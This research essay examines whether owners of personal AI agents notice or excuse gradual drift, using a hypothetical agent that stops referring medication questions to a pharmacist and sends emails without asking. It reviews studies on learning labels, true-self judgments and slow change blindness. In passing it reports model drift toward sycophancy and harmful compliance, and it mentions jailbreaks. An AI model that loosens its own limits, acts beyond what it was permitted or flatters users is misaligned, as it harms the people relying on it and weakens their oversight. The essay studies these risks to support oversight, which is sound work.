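Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested that suggestion in *Watch Me Improve*. They asked 452 people recruited online to imagine managing a call center and to estimate how many calls would come in on a given day. Participants knew that an average day brought 5,000 calls, and they had six clues, such as the day of the week and recent sales. After eight practice rounds, they made a ninth estimate that determined their bonus.

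Each participant had an advisor, introduced as either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software". In four of the six groups, the advisor also gave an estimate in every practice round, and participants then saw the true number of calls. The other two groups practiced alone and met the advisor only in the ninth round.

Half of the participants who practiced with an advisor had one that improved. Its error fell from 12.0% in the first round to 7.8% in the second and 4.5% in the eighth. The other participants had an advisor whose error varied between 4.5% and 6.3% without steadily improving, and also ended at 4.5%. The improving advisor had a higher average error, 6.3% compared with 5.5%. Its introduction did not mention learning, so participants could learn of the improvement only from its results.

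In the ninth round, participants made a first guess, saw the advisor's estimate and could then revise their own. Berger and colleagues used these three numbers to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised guess − first guess) / (advisor's estimate − first guess)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose someone first guesses 5,000 calls and the software advises 6,000. Participants gave software that had not improved an average weight of 39.9%, which would move the guess to 5,000 + 0.399 × 1,000 = 5,399. They gave improving software 63.6%, which would move it to 5,636. The averages for all six groups were:

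| Experience with the advisor | Human expert | Software |
|---|---|---|
| None before the ninth round | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Eight rounds without improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Eight rounds with improvement | 54.9% | 63.6% |

People who had never seen the software make a mistake gave it the most weight. Seeing it improve restored much of the trust lost through its errors, but did not raise trust above its starting level.

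The results for the human expert may matter more for Marta. Eight rounds of errors without improvement did not reduce people's reliance on the expert, though the same errors from software did. Berger and colleagues predicted that improvement would help only the software, because people already assume that a human can learn. If a growth story leads Marta to assume the same of Otto, she might keep relying on it through repeated errors, even if she sees no improvement. The experiment did not test this, and the evidence is somewhat weak even for its own setting, because the gap between the expert and the software that did not improve was only marginally significant.

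### A record of improvement and a bare label

Participants in the call-center experiment had evidence of learning because they could compare each estimate with the true number. The claim that Otto has matured may be correct, but Marta can't check it against anything, whether she makes it herself or reads it in an app.

In at least one of the seven studies in *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022), participants chose whether a trained psychologist or an algorithm would be better at judging someone's personality. According to Walsh, in *Building Trust with the Algorithms in Our Lives*, 75% preferred the psychologist when they had no further information. Other participants read that both had been right 60% of the time in the first three months, 70% by six months and 80% over the course of the first year. Of these, 66% chose the algorithm, compared with 25% of the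 first group, even though the psychologist had an identical record.

That is a large effect, but improvement may not explain all of it. As Walsh describes the study, the first group saw no accuracy figures. Some people in the second group may have chosen the algorithm because it was now right 80% of the time, and would have chosen it if it had been that accurate from the start. The call-center experiment controls for this better, because both versions of the software were equally accurate in the last practice round.

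*Preventing algorithm aversion* (Chacon, Kausel and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 participants could earn money for good decisions about finance or health. People used an algorithm more when it carried a "learning" label. Once the advice became accurate enough, use of the labeled algorithm rose more than use of the unlabeled one. The label seems to have made people give the algorithm more credit for good results. This finding concerns advice that was improving, so it doesn't show how people would respond to an agent that drifts, which may keep the label while its results get worse.

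Older research bears more directly on growth stories because it gave people a reason for a system's errors. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it err, but trusted it more if they knew why it might err. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), reviewing this work, notes that the explanation raised trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them. "It's still learning" also explains errors, but more vaguely than a technical account of how the aid worked. That vagueness might make it less convincing to an owner, or easier for her to apply to every new fault.

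News of an update may work in a similar way. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and another in which simply telling users that a model had been updated helped restore trust after failures. Both results could occur without users thinking that the system is growing up, since they may just assume that a new version is better.

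### Chatbots and robots

No known experiment has put a learning label on a chatbot and measured how people respond to its errors, but *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, published in April 2026, reports that people who saw a generative AI tool make more errors used it less. Whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference.

Some people excuse an AI's errors on the grounds that it can learn, even when nobody has suggested this to them. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people about chatbots that apologized for different kinds of error, and sorted the comments by theme. About 10% of responses to factual errors expressed a belief that AI can improve over time, as did 14% of responses to hallucinations, where the chatbot had made something up. The paper lists no such theme for biased answers, although 40% of those responses called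 the error minor. In 20% of the responses to hallucinations, people said that their trust would depend on how the AI performed in future.

People can also excuse an AI system by pointing to its limits. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of human and AI tutors, one student blamed an AI's grading mistake on its limited memory. Another explained a grading mistake as ordinary human fallibility. These are only two comments, and the researchers treat them only as a reason to study the question. But they show that a person who rejects the growth story may still excuse an AI's errors because of its limits, an explanation that gives even less reason to expect improvement.

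In the robot experiments reported in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), researchers expected people to correct a robot according to how much they trusted it, but found strong evidence of the opposite. They suggest that people expect a lot of a capable robot and intervene at any sign that it may fall short, but may give a less capable one the "benefit of the doubt" and wait until it is clearly about to fail.

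If this explanation is right, different versions of the maturation story could have opposite effects. An owner who thinks her agent is still a beginner would expect little and step in late, while one who thinks it has grown up would expect more and might object sooner to its mistakes. Marta might forgive Otto's mistakes in April because it is new, then be annoyed by the same mistakes in August because she thinks it has matured.

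A robot can also regain people's trust without any talk of learning. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot picking up and moving objects. After each video, participants bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Judging by their bets, they lost confidence after a failure and regained it after watching the robot succeed, though it had not apologized or promised to improve. An owner who trusts her agent again after a few good days may therefore be responding only to its performance.

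Violette and colleagues also found that people minded less when the robot moved smoothly but chose the wrong object or place than when it fumbled or froze. They mistook some of the wrong choices for successes. An email that Otto sends without asking would be a similar failure, because it arrives, says what Marta would have said, and shows no sign that anything went wrong.

How much an explanation matters may depend on a person's outlook. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot partly repaired trust by using facial expressions and sounds after errors on construction-style tasks. Optimistic participants accepted a single failure as part of working with a robot and did not ask for new evidence. Pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct itself. A story about the robot learning would probably appeal more to the optimists,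 who were already forgiving without one.

### When more trust is reasonable

Trusting a system that has visibly improved can be good judgment. In a pretest for the call-center experiment, people's own estimates were off by 5.5% on average. If two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best combination weights each by the inverse of its squared typical error. Someone who expected the improving software to stay at its latest error of 4.5% should therefore have given it a weight of about 5.5² / (5.5² + 4.5²) = 0.60, compared with 0.50 for someone who expected the other version to return to its average error of 5.5%.

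The actual weights were 0.64 and 0.40. By this calculation, people trusted the improving software about as much as it deserved and the other version too little. The calculation is approximate because people and software worked from the same clues and may have made some of the same errors. But it gives no sign that watching a system learn made people too tolerant of its errors.

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* also finds that people respond fairly sensibly to errors. When participants knew that an AI and a human forecaster had made equally large errors, they did not abandon the AI. Their aversion to it faded as its known error became smaller.

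Reliance can increase even when the system isn't learning. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, participants predicted whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. They used it more as the rounds went by, because they learned from feedback and payment how poor their own guesses were. Marta may likewise have learned over the summer what to ask Otto and how. If their errands now go more smoothly, she could credit Otto with an improvement that was partly due to her.

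People also tolerate errors more when they have some control over the system. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. Owners of personal agents can change a great deal, including the persona file, so they may put up with errors because they feel able to fix them. Replika's invitation to "teach" the companion could appeal to users for this reason, and also because it suggests growth.

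The researchers who ran the learning experiments generally treat more reliance on algorithms as a gain. Chacon and colleagues call algorithm aversion "economically harmful", and Reich told Walsh that "it seems important we learn to trust and appreciate" algorithms. Berger and colleagues advise companies to show users how a system's performance has improved, for instance in periodic reports. The advice is reasonable for forecasting, where algorithms often outperform people and refusing their help leads to worse decisions.

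But a label that makes people use a good algorithm more could also make them use a bad one more. Berger and colleagues' advice avoids some of this risk, because a company would have to show real results. A label on its own is easy to add, and a vendor could leave it in place after the algorithm stopped improving.

Even an accurate record may cover the wrong thing. A single number showed how well the call-center software did its one job, but an agent has many jobs, and a record of its completed tasks would not show the weakened refusals that Zhao and colleagues found.

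### Without the right answer

Participants in the call-center experiment learned the true number of calls after every practice round. Owners rarely get such feedback. The pharmacy may write back to correct a date of birth, but nobody tells Marta whether Otto's advice about a quarrel with her sister was good. When Otto stops asking before it sends an email, there is no true value to compare its behavior with.

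Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show how much this matters with a language model. Their student participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer each time. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some students and always wrong for others.

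In one of the experiments, the model argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, a model that had always been right talked 67% out of their correct answer, while a model that had always been wrong succeeded with 21%. Among students who had not seen the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

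Jones and colleagues did not tell anyone that the model was learning, so the experiment can't show whether a label would have made students more forgiving. But it suggests that the findings about improving algorithms depend on conditions most owners lack. Without correct answers, Marta could not watch the errors shrink as the call-center participants did, and would have only the label or her own impression to go on.

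Feedback also did not show the students why the model was wrong. Those who had seen it fail four times in a row rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. In fact, the researchers had told the model to mislead them. An owner who sees repeated faults also has to find an explanation, and a growth story gives her a kind one, that the system is still learning.

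The same research shows why reliance is a poor measure of whether people notice faults. In another experiment without feedback, students used a seven-point scale to rate how often their model was wrong. They rated the always-wrong model 4.0 and the always-right model 3.0, so they had apparently sensed some of the difference. Yet on the final question, which they felt unsure about, the always-wrong model persuaded 89% of its students and the always-right model 90%.

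Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, similarly found that advice influenced people's guesses whatever they believed about its quality, in a laboratory task that paid them for good guesses. So if a learning label makes people rely on a system more, they may have missed its errors, seen the errors but expected fewer in future, or doubted the advice and followed it anyway. In the call-center experiment, a participant who noticed all of the software's errors and another who ignored them could both have given its last estimate a weight of 60%.

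## Is a welcome change taken for the agent's true self?

Suppose that in April Marta asks Otto whether she can take a second blood pressure tablet on a bad day, and Otto tells her to ask the pharmacist. In August she asks again and Otto answers. She may think that he has dropped a stiff manner that was never really his. If an update later makes Otto send her back to the pharmacist, she may think that the company has gagged him. Experiments on "learning" labels can't test this reaction, because Marta believes that Otto was like this all along, not that he got better with practice.

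Psychologists have studied the same kind of judgment about people. They use "true self" to mean what ordinary people regard as the deepest and most authentic part of a person, and contrast it with the "surface self", which a person picks up from society or from others. Their experiments measure which changes people attribute to the true self, whether or not true selves exist.

### Good changes and true selves

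Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) proposed that people tend to believe everyone is good deep down. In their first study, 130 people read about changes in someone's behavior. Some changes were for the better and some for the worse, in areas such as drinking, parenting and the treatment of ethnic minorities. Others were neutral, such as a switch between a Mac and a PC. Participants chose whether each change came from the person's true self, the surface self or neither. They chose the true self more often for good changes than for bad ones.

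*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated this study with 803 Americans. Participants chose from the original answers and also rated, on separate scales from 0 to 100, how much each change reflected the true self and the surface self.

| Type of change | Chose "true self" | True-self rating | Surface-self rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 68% | 68.4 | 47.4 |
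| Bad | 54% | 54.9 | 47.6 |
| Neutral | 37% | 45.7 | 54.3 |

The main effect replicated, although it was smaller on the original measures than in 2014. The vignette about alcoholism produced one of the widest gaps: 65% of participants attributed a change for the better to the person's true self, compared with 35% for a change for the worse.

The results for the surface self are mixed. When participants had to choose a single answer, they attributed 44% of bad changes to the surface self, compared with 31% of good ones. On the separate scales, however, the surface-self ratings for good and bad changes were almost identical. Even when choosing a single answer, participants attributed most bad changes to the true self. The evidence that people attribute bad changes to outside influence is therefore weaker than the evidence that they attribute good changes to who someone is, though a common summary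 of this research makes both claims.

The vignette closest to companionship, about a romantic partner who changed, was also an exception. Participants chose the true self about equally often whether the change was for the better (63%) or the worse (68%), though on a separate nine-point scale they saw somewhat more of the true self in the partner who improved. In the vignette about a boss, they chose the true self more often when the change was for the worse.

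Newman and colleagues' second study, with 201 people, is more useful for thinking about Marta because it tested whether the observer's own values matter. Participants read about people who had moved towards liberal or conservative views, for example from sexism to belief in equality or from atheism to religion. They rated whether "there was always something deep within them" that had called the person to change until their true self emerged, wording that is close to a self-discovery story. When Lee and Feldman repeated the study, liberals and conservatives each gave higher ratings to changes towards their own politics. The 414 liberals rated liberal changes at 6.11 out of 9 and conservative ones at 4.89, while the 218 conservatives rated conservative changes at 6.63 and liberal ones at 5.57. The effect was much larger than in the original 2014 study.

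FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists only one replication, by Lee and Feldman, and records it as a success. The method still has weaknesses. Some participants found the abrupt changes in the vignettes confusing. All of them were judging an imaginary stranger who was "different from you in almost every way", whereas Marta has been talking to Otto for months.

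### Phineas Gage, improved

Related experiments examine whether people still see a changed person as the same person. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker. He survived but reportedly became much crueler, and some who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have used his story to argue that a large enough change in personality seems to end one person and begin another.

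Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, suspected that the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. He gave 140 people one of two versions of the story. In one, a kind Phineas became cruel after the accident. In the other, a cruel Phineas became kind. Participants then read two opinions. Art thought that Phineas had changed but was still the same person, while Bart thought that the original Phineas no longer existed. Participants rated whom they agreed with on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant more agreement with Bart. The average was 2.61 when Phineas improved and 3.26 when he got worse.

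The difference is modest, and both groups leaned towards Art. Tobia found a similar gap in a second experiment, also with 140 people, based on a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman plans to give his land to the peasants. Fearing that he may lose his ideals, he makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan whatever he says later. In middle age he asks her to release him. Tobia also reversed the story, so that the man came to want to give the land away. Participants were more inclined in the original version than in the reversed one to say that the older man was a different person who could not release his wife from the promise.

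Marta could face a version of the wife's problem. If she had asked Otto in April to keep sending her to the pharmacist even if she later objected, she would have to decide in August whether that request still counted. The results suggest she would stand by it more readily if she thought Otto had got worse since April. If she liked the new Otto, she might feel that the same Otto had reconsidered.

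But people may not mean such talk literally. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated the Gage experiment with 301 people and analyzed the answers of 268. They found nearly the same gap on the original scale, 2.65 against 3.32. They also asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. At least 92% answered "one", whether Phineas had become kinder or crueler.

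They found the same pattern with a story about Jim, an accountant who receives new brain tissue after a car crash. Participants agreed less that he was "still Jim" if he had no moral conscience or no memories after the surgery, but most still counted Jim before and after as one person. When users say after an update that their companion is "gone" or has become "someone else", they may likewise know what has happened to the software and be expressing how much the change matters to them.

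### What the experiments predict for an agent

If people judge agents as they judge strangers, Marta will tend to credit a dropped refusal to Otto's real self when she approves of the change. Convenience alone may not be enough, since people in Lee and Feldman's study were least likely to attribute neutral changes, such as the switch of computer, to the true self. Marta has little reason to think about who Otto really is if she is merely glad to be spared a trip to the pharmacy, but more if the new answer strikes her as honest or as a sign of trust. An owner who valued caution above frankness might instead see the old refusal as the real Otto.

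Taylor, Kalbach and Rose offer a different explanation of how people judge identity. On a research poster, they report three studies in which a person's purpose directly affected whether people judged him to be the same person, while his moral character did not. If they are right, Marta's view of the change in Otto depends on what she thinks Otto is for. An owner who wants an agent to get things done could see the loss of a refusal as a return to its purpose, while an owner who relies on her agent to stop her making mistakes would see the same loss as a fault.

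The evidence for the prediction about restored refusals is weaker. People in the replication attributed bad changes to the surface self more than good ones when they had to choose a single answer, but not when they rated the surface self separately. Otto also differs from the strangers in the vignettes because a company can rewrite it overnight. If Otto starts refusing again after an update, Marta may blame the vendor because the vendor is responsible. Her judgment would show a bias only if she credited Otto with welcome changes that the vendor had also made.

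There is some evidence that such judgments extend to other things. De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues found that whether people see a trait as good or bad can influence whether they think "an individual object" is still the same one. The closest result for chatbots comes from the Replika research. Users who imagined that their companion had become much better with language felt more strongly that it was no longer the same companion than users who imagined no change. But that experiment concerned skill, not morality, and the researchers did not compare the improvement with an equally large decline.

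Also, none of these experiments tested whether people would notice the change in the first place, because the researchers told participants what had changed. Believing in Otto's true self could lead Marta to approve of the new answer about her tablets, so she would have no reason to report or reverse it. The experiments give no direct evidence that this belief would keep her from noticing that the answer was new.

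### Companions that seem to emerge

Companion users' accounts fit parts of this prediction. Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied preferred to discover a companion's identity over time instead of writing it into the settings. One described a companion that could "make decisions on what to say and how to say it". Another called a companion's sense of self "as real and complex as any person". Realizing that "this is something bigger" changed how one interviewee treated the AI.

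Users described unwelcome changes as suppression. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, survey respondents wrote that their companions had been "lobotomized" or "censored". Lee and colleagues found that people generally described model changes as outside forces acting on the companion, much as other users blamed the platform for cold replies.

By contrast, when a vendor made a welcome change, such as a larger memory or a new way to interact, respondents tended to report a deeper relationship and a more autonomous companion. Vendors made the unwelcome changes too, but people felt those took away the companion's freedom. A respondent who liked GPT-5 thought it had improved the companion's "emotional intelligence", describing an update as the companion's own progress.

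We would expect this pattern from the true-self research, but it has a simpler explanation. Lee and colleagues defined autonomy as a companion's freedom to act within the limits of its platform. A larger memory lets a companion do more and new safeguards let it do less, so respondents may have been describing the changes accurately. The researchers also did not ask how people reacted when a companion stopped refusing something, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

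Some users also saw a true self in unpleasant behavior. Several described being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship. Others said that a companion seemed more authentic when it got angry at them for questioning its agency. These users may have admired the companion for standing up for itself, in which case they were still finding a true self in what they valued. But if both flattery and anger can count as signs of the real self, almost any change can fit the story of growth, and users who believe it will rarely see behavior that makes them doubt it.

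Respect for the companion's self can also lead a user to leave its limits in place. One interviewee refused to use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, because "to me, that's like trying to hack it". The true-self prediction would have to account for people like her, who think it is wrong to force a change even if they might enjoy the result.

Where people discuss such changes may also matter. One interviewee said that some users insist a companion is only a machine, while others suspect "a little bit more". Another said that people who post about "emergent behaviour" on Reddit are told they are mentally ill and should "go touch grass". Lee and colleagues say that these disputes have driven the two camps apart. If Marta posted Otto's new answer about tablets as a sign of awakening, one camp might mock her and the other might congratulate her, but neither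 response would help her find out why Otto had stopped mentioning the pharmacist.

These accounts come from people who chose to take part. Lee and colleagues received 502 survey responses and kept 43 after removing spam and low-quality answers. They recruited through companion communities and TikTok in the months after the GPT-5 update, when complaints about suppression were common. They left the questions about human-like qualities out of the survey for two of the Reddit communities because of concerns that the wording implied AI was conscious. Talk of emergence also appears in the chat logs of delusional spirals, but those logs come from people whose chatbot use had already harmed them.

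### The view that drift is real development

Some users deny that they are missing anything. They say they have noticed the change and that it is the best thing about their companion. They see what researchers call "drift" as depth, and they think correcting it would destroy something valuable.

House of Solance's *Coherence, Not Conformity* (2026), a newsletter article by people in the "AI relationship community", makes this case in response to *The Assistant Axis*, in which Lu and colleagues measured how far models drift from their standard assistant character. The writers note that the study links drift to emotional disclosure and to conversations about the model's own nature. "These are the exact techniques we use to build depth," they write. They concede that the study documents real harms, including a conversation in which a model went along with a user's wish to leave the world behind.

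Their best argument is that distance from the assistant is not the same as harm. In one of the study's experiments, "angel" and "demon" characters sat at similar distances from the assistant, yet the demon gave harmful responses about 35% of the time and the angel only about 5%. The writers add that the assistant character reflects what the models absorbed from their training data about therapists, consultants and coaches, rather than an ideal that anyone designed. Pulling a model back towards it therefore means pulling it "toward an average". Models that the researchers pushed towards the assistant also became more reluctant to play any other role.

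House of Solance distinguishes shallow drift, in which a model goes wherever the conversation pushes it, from a stable character that a user has deliberately built with documents and memory systems. It quotes Jack Lindsey, who supervised the study by Lu and colleagues, as calling one of the harmful conversations "shallow sycophancy". Lu and colleagues tested three open models without such characters, so their results don't show whether a carefully built companion would drift the same way.

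Not every change to an agent is damage, since the agent did not necessarily behave better at the start. When Marta first used Otto, its behavior came from defaults written for strangers. The people Lee and colleagues interviewed also described benefits, including help with loneliness and past trauma, and one called the relationship "the most healing one that I had until now". One survey respondent said that changes to the platform had "scrambled the personal rhythm" of daily life. A correction that makes a companion safer can still be a loss for its user, even if the companion has no inner life.

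Calling the change *genuine development* goes further and has weaker support. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended largely on the user's latest message, which suggests that little had built up inside the model. A companion's documents and memories accumulate, but Fabes and colleagues argue that this changes only a configuration that someone can edit or delete. A user could accept that argument and still value the change.

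None of this settles whether users would notice a harmful change. The writers at House of Solance are probably better able than most to notice one, because their identity documents and correction procedures give them a baseline. But such documents help a user check whether the companion is still in character, and a harmful change can be in character. If Marta had written that Otto was warm and trusted her judgment, his new answer about the tablets would match that description better than his old one did.

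The distinction between depth and shallow drift has a similar weakness. A user has to decide which she is seeing, and the true-self experiments suggest that her own values will influence her decision. Researchers have values too, and they choose the standard assistant as their reference point. But they can count harmful responses separately from measuring distance from that reference point, as Lu and colleagues did with the angel and the demon. A user who relies on her sense of who her companion really is lacks this second measure.

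The article House of Solance describes its writers' test of a companion called Chadrien, which refused to endorse uploading one's consciousness and urged the user to "stay in the world". The writers took the refusal as a sign of genuine care. People who think this way might well notice if Chadrien stopped refusing, but a single test of a dramatic request is weak evidence of whether they would notice small limits loosening over months.

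They also propose that vendors adjust their safeguards to the user. New users and anyone showing signs of isolation or spiraling would get tight limits, while established users with "no harm signals" would get looser ones. This would spare many people a correction they don't need. However, the signals they list mostly concern the user's own state. Marta could be cheerful, sociable and fond of Otto while it gave her bad advice about her tablets, and her months of contented use would count as a reason to loosen its limits further.

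## Do people miss gradual change, or see it and excuse it?

Marta's contentment could mean that she hasn't noticed Otto answering questions it used to refer to the pharmacist, or that she has noticed and doesn't mind. Psychologists tell such cases apart using signal detection theory, which compares how often a person flags a real change with how often she flags behavior that hasn't changed.

### Two reasons for flagging less

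In this theory, every session with Otto gives Marta an impression of how far it has strayed from its usual behavior. That impression tends to be stronger when a limit has been loosened, but some normal sessions look odder than some changed ones. Her sensitivity is how well she tells changed behavior from normal. Her criterion is how strong that impression must be before she flags a session.

Suppose she reads the records of 100 sessions. In 20 of them Otto did something it used to ask about first, and in the other 80 it behaved as it always had. She flags 16 of the 20, a hit rate of 0.80, and 16 of the 80, a false-alarm rate of 0.20. The theory converts each rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. The z-score of 0.80 is 0.84, and the z-score of 0.20 is −0.84. Then:

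sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = 0

A sensitivity of 0 would mean she was guessing. A criterion of 0 means she leans neither towards flagging nor letting things pass, and a positive criterion means she wants more evidence before flagging.

Now suppose that Marta comes to think of Otto as growing up, and reads another 100 sessions with the same mix. Her results could get worse in two ways:

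| | Loosened limits flagged (of 20) | Normal sessions flagged (of 80) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 16 | 16 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Excusing | 10 | 4 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Missing | 12 | 32 | 0.51 | 0 |

When she excuses changes, she can still tell the two kinds of session apart almost as well as before, but she wants much more evidence before she objects. When she misses changes, she can hardly tell the sessions apart, though she wants no more evidence than before. She catches 12 loosened limits when she is missing changes and only 10 when she is excusing them, so anyone who counted only those catches would get the two cases backwards. Telling the cases apart requires counting her false alarms too.

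Wanting more evidence is sometimes reasonable. At first Marta got 20 sessions wrong, 4 by missing a loosened limit and 16 by flagging normal behavior. When she excuses changes, she gets only 14 wrong, because most sessions are normal and she now wrongly flags fewer of them. But she misses 6 more loosened limits in exchange for 12 fewer false alarms, which is worse overall if a miss does more than twice the harm of a false alarm. That trade may be worthwhile if Otto has only begun to add jokes to her emails, but it probably isn't if Otto has begun to advise her on blood pressure tablets.

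A higher criterion also doesn't prove that she is making excuses. A growth story might make every session, changed or not, look slightly more normal to her. She would then flag 10 and 4 as well, without excusing anything. To find out, researchers would have to ask her first what Otto did and then whether she minded. They would also need to follow her results over time, because a single score for the whole summer would combine early changes too small for almost anyone to see with later ones that are hard to overlook.

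### Slow changes in plain sight

Experiments on vision give the clearest evidence that people can miss a slow change completely. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, showed people a cartoon living room in which a large couch slowly changed color. Each person watched once, for a random time of up to 40 seconds, without knowing the couch could change. In the experiment that first asked viewers whether they had noticed a change, 43 of 198 (22%) said yes.

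The viewers also picked the couch's current color from a color wheel while the couch was still on the screen. For every ten degrees the couch's color had moved around the wheel, their choices moved by only about three and a half degrees. Among those who had noticed nothing, the choice hardly depended on how far the color had moved. People who watched for the full 40 seconds tended to pick the color the couch had shown about 27 seconds earlier.

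Frey and Whitney attribute this to serial dependence, in which the visual system blends recent images into the current one. Each new shade looks more like the previous one than it is, so the change doesn't stand out. They argue that the viewers were paying attention, because the viewers knew a question was coming and chose colors with some precision. Attention may have strengthened the effect. If so, this is a different failure from automation complacency.

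In another of their experiments, the couch turned into a boat of the same color just as the question appeared. People's choices then lagged behind the true color by an average of 6 degrees instead of 18, and 98 of 185 said they had noticed a change. The question was about the couch, but some of them may have meant the boat. Still, the smaller errors suggest that people judge more accurately when they think they are looking at something new. A growth story instead encourages people to assume that Otto in August is the same individual as Otto in April. Nobody has tested whether this assumption hides changes in behavior as it seems to hide changes in color.

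People are much more likely to miss a change when it happens slowly. In *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) told people to look for changes in 20-second cartoon videos. In three of the videos, a large area went from yellow to orange over 16 seconds, and none of the 50 people who watched one of them reported it. When the same areas changed color quickly, nearly 80% of a separate group noticed.

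Repetition did not help either. Another 132 people watched five videos each and could report changes after every one. Four of them caught a slow change, and none caught more than one. These videos also contained quick changes, which might have distracted the viewers, so the researchers removed the quick changes and showed three videos each to 58 more people. That group caught 4 of 174 slow changes.

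A viewer could in principle catch a slow change by comparing the present with a memory of the start. To test what people remember, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, covered the changing area at the end of a video and asked whether a comparison image matched what had been there just before. They concluded that people had at least two memories of the area: a detailed but fragile one that covered only recent moments, and a longer-lasting one that was too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change. Comparing the two would not have revealed the change.

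Marta's memory of April may have a similar weakness. She may remember that Otto was careful and polite, which is true and which she probably won't forget, but she can't tell from such a general impression whether it used to ask before sending an email.

These results are about missing change, not excusing it, because viewers had no reason to excuse a change in a couch's color. They don't provide a sensitivity score, because every video in the noticing experiments contained a slow change, so false alarms couldn't be counted. Noticing a change in color is also very different from noticing a change in conduct. Marta meets Otto in separate sessions, sometimes days apart, and has to interpret what it does. The gaps could make a change easier to see by breaking the continuity, or harder by giving her more time to forget.

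### Misconduct that grows by degrees

People can excuse bad conduct, which makes an experiment on conduct more relevant to Otto but harder to interpret. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four studies in which people accepted dishonest estimates more readily if the dishonesty had grown gradually. Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

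The paper's figures therefore can't support a conclusion about Marta. Its design is still useful, because the researchers changed people's reasons for approving a bad estimate while keeping the estimates the same.

Participants looked at photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of the amount. To approve it, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. Half of them saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14 in the eleventh. The other half saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates until round 16.

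In the first study, with 76 people, the group that had seen a gradual rise reportedly approved 52% of the inflated estimates, compared with 24% in the group that had seen a jump. But participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved. The computer checked one approval in ten and charged $5 if the estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in penalties, so someone who knew the estimate was false could still approve it without losing money on average. The results could mean that participants missed the gradual change, or that they saw it and excused it.

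The later studies tried to separate missing a change from excusing it. In the second study, 74 people saw twelve rounds of estimates and then made four of their own, earning money only if they were within 10% of the truth. Their guesses averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump. This would suggest that the gradual rise had changed how much money people saw in the jar, which counts as missing the change. Gino and Bazerman acknowledge that these participants may instead have thought they could get away with a higher figure. Also, $11.14 is well below $14, so many of the people who had approved $14 probably didn't believe it.

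The third study, with 148 people, paid some participants for approvals as before and gave others a flat fee. Approval rates after a gradual rise were 56% for those paid for approvals and 31% for those on the flat fee. After a jump, they were 32% and 16%. Paying for approvals could not have made the jars harder to judge, so the extra approvals look like excusing. In the fourth study, 65 people earned a dollar for each correct judgment, so they had no financial reason to approve an estimate they saw through. They approved 19% of the inflated estimates after a gradual rise and 3% after a jump. If the results had held up, this would have been the paper's best evidence that people miss gradual change.

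Even if the data were sound, the group that saw a gradual rise might have done worse because it had less chance to learn what an honest estimate looked like, rather than because the change was slow. It saw only three estimates within 10% of the truth, while the group that saw a jump first saw ten accurate ones. Marta could have the same problem if Otto began to drift in its second week, because she would have had little time to see how it behaved before.

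### Advice that slowly gets worse

*Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human agent gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike agents held up better as the advice got worse, an effect the researchers call "trust resilience". The effect was larger when there was more uncertainty, and it largely disappeared when the agents tried to repair lost trust as a person might.

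This is the closest published result to the worry about growth stories, since it combines a slow decline with an agent that seems like a person. But measuring trust, like measuring reliance, doesn't show whether people missed the errors or forgave them.

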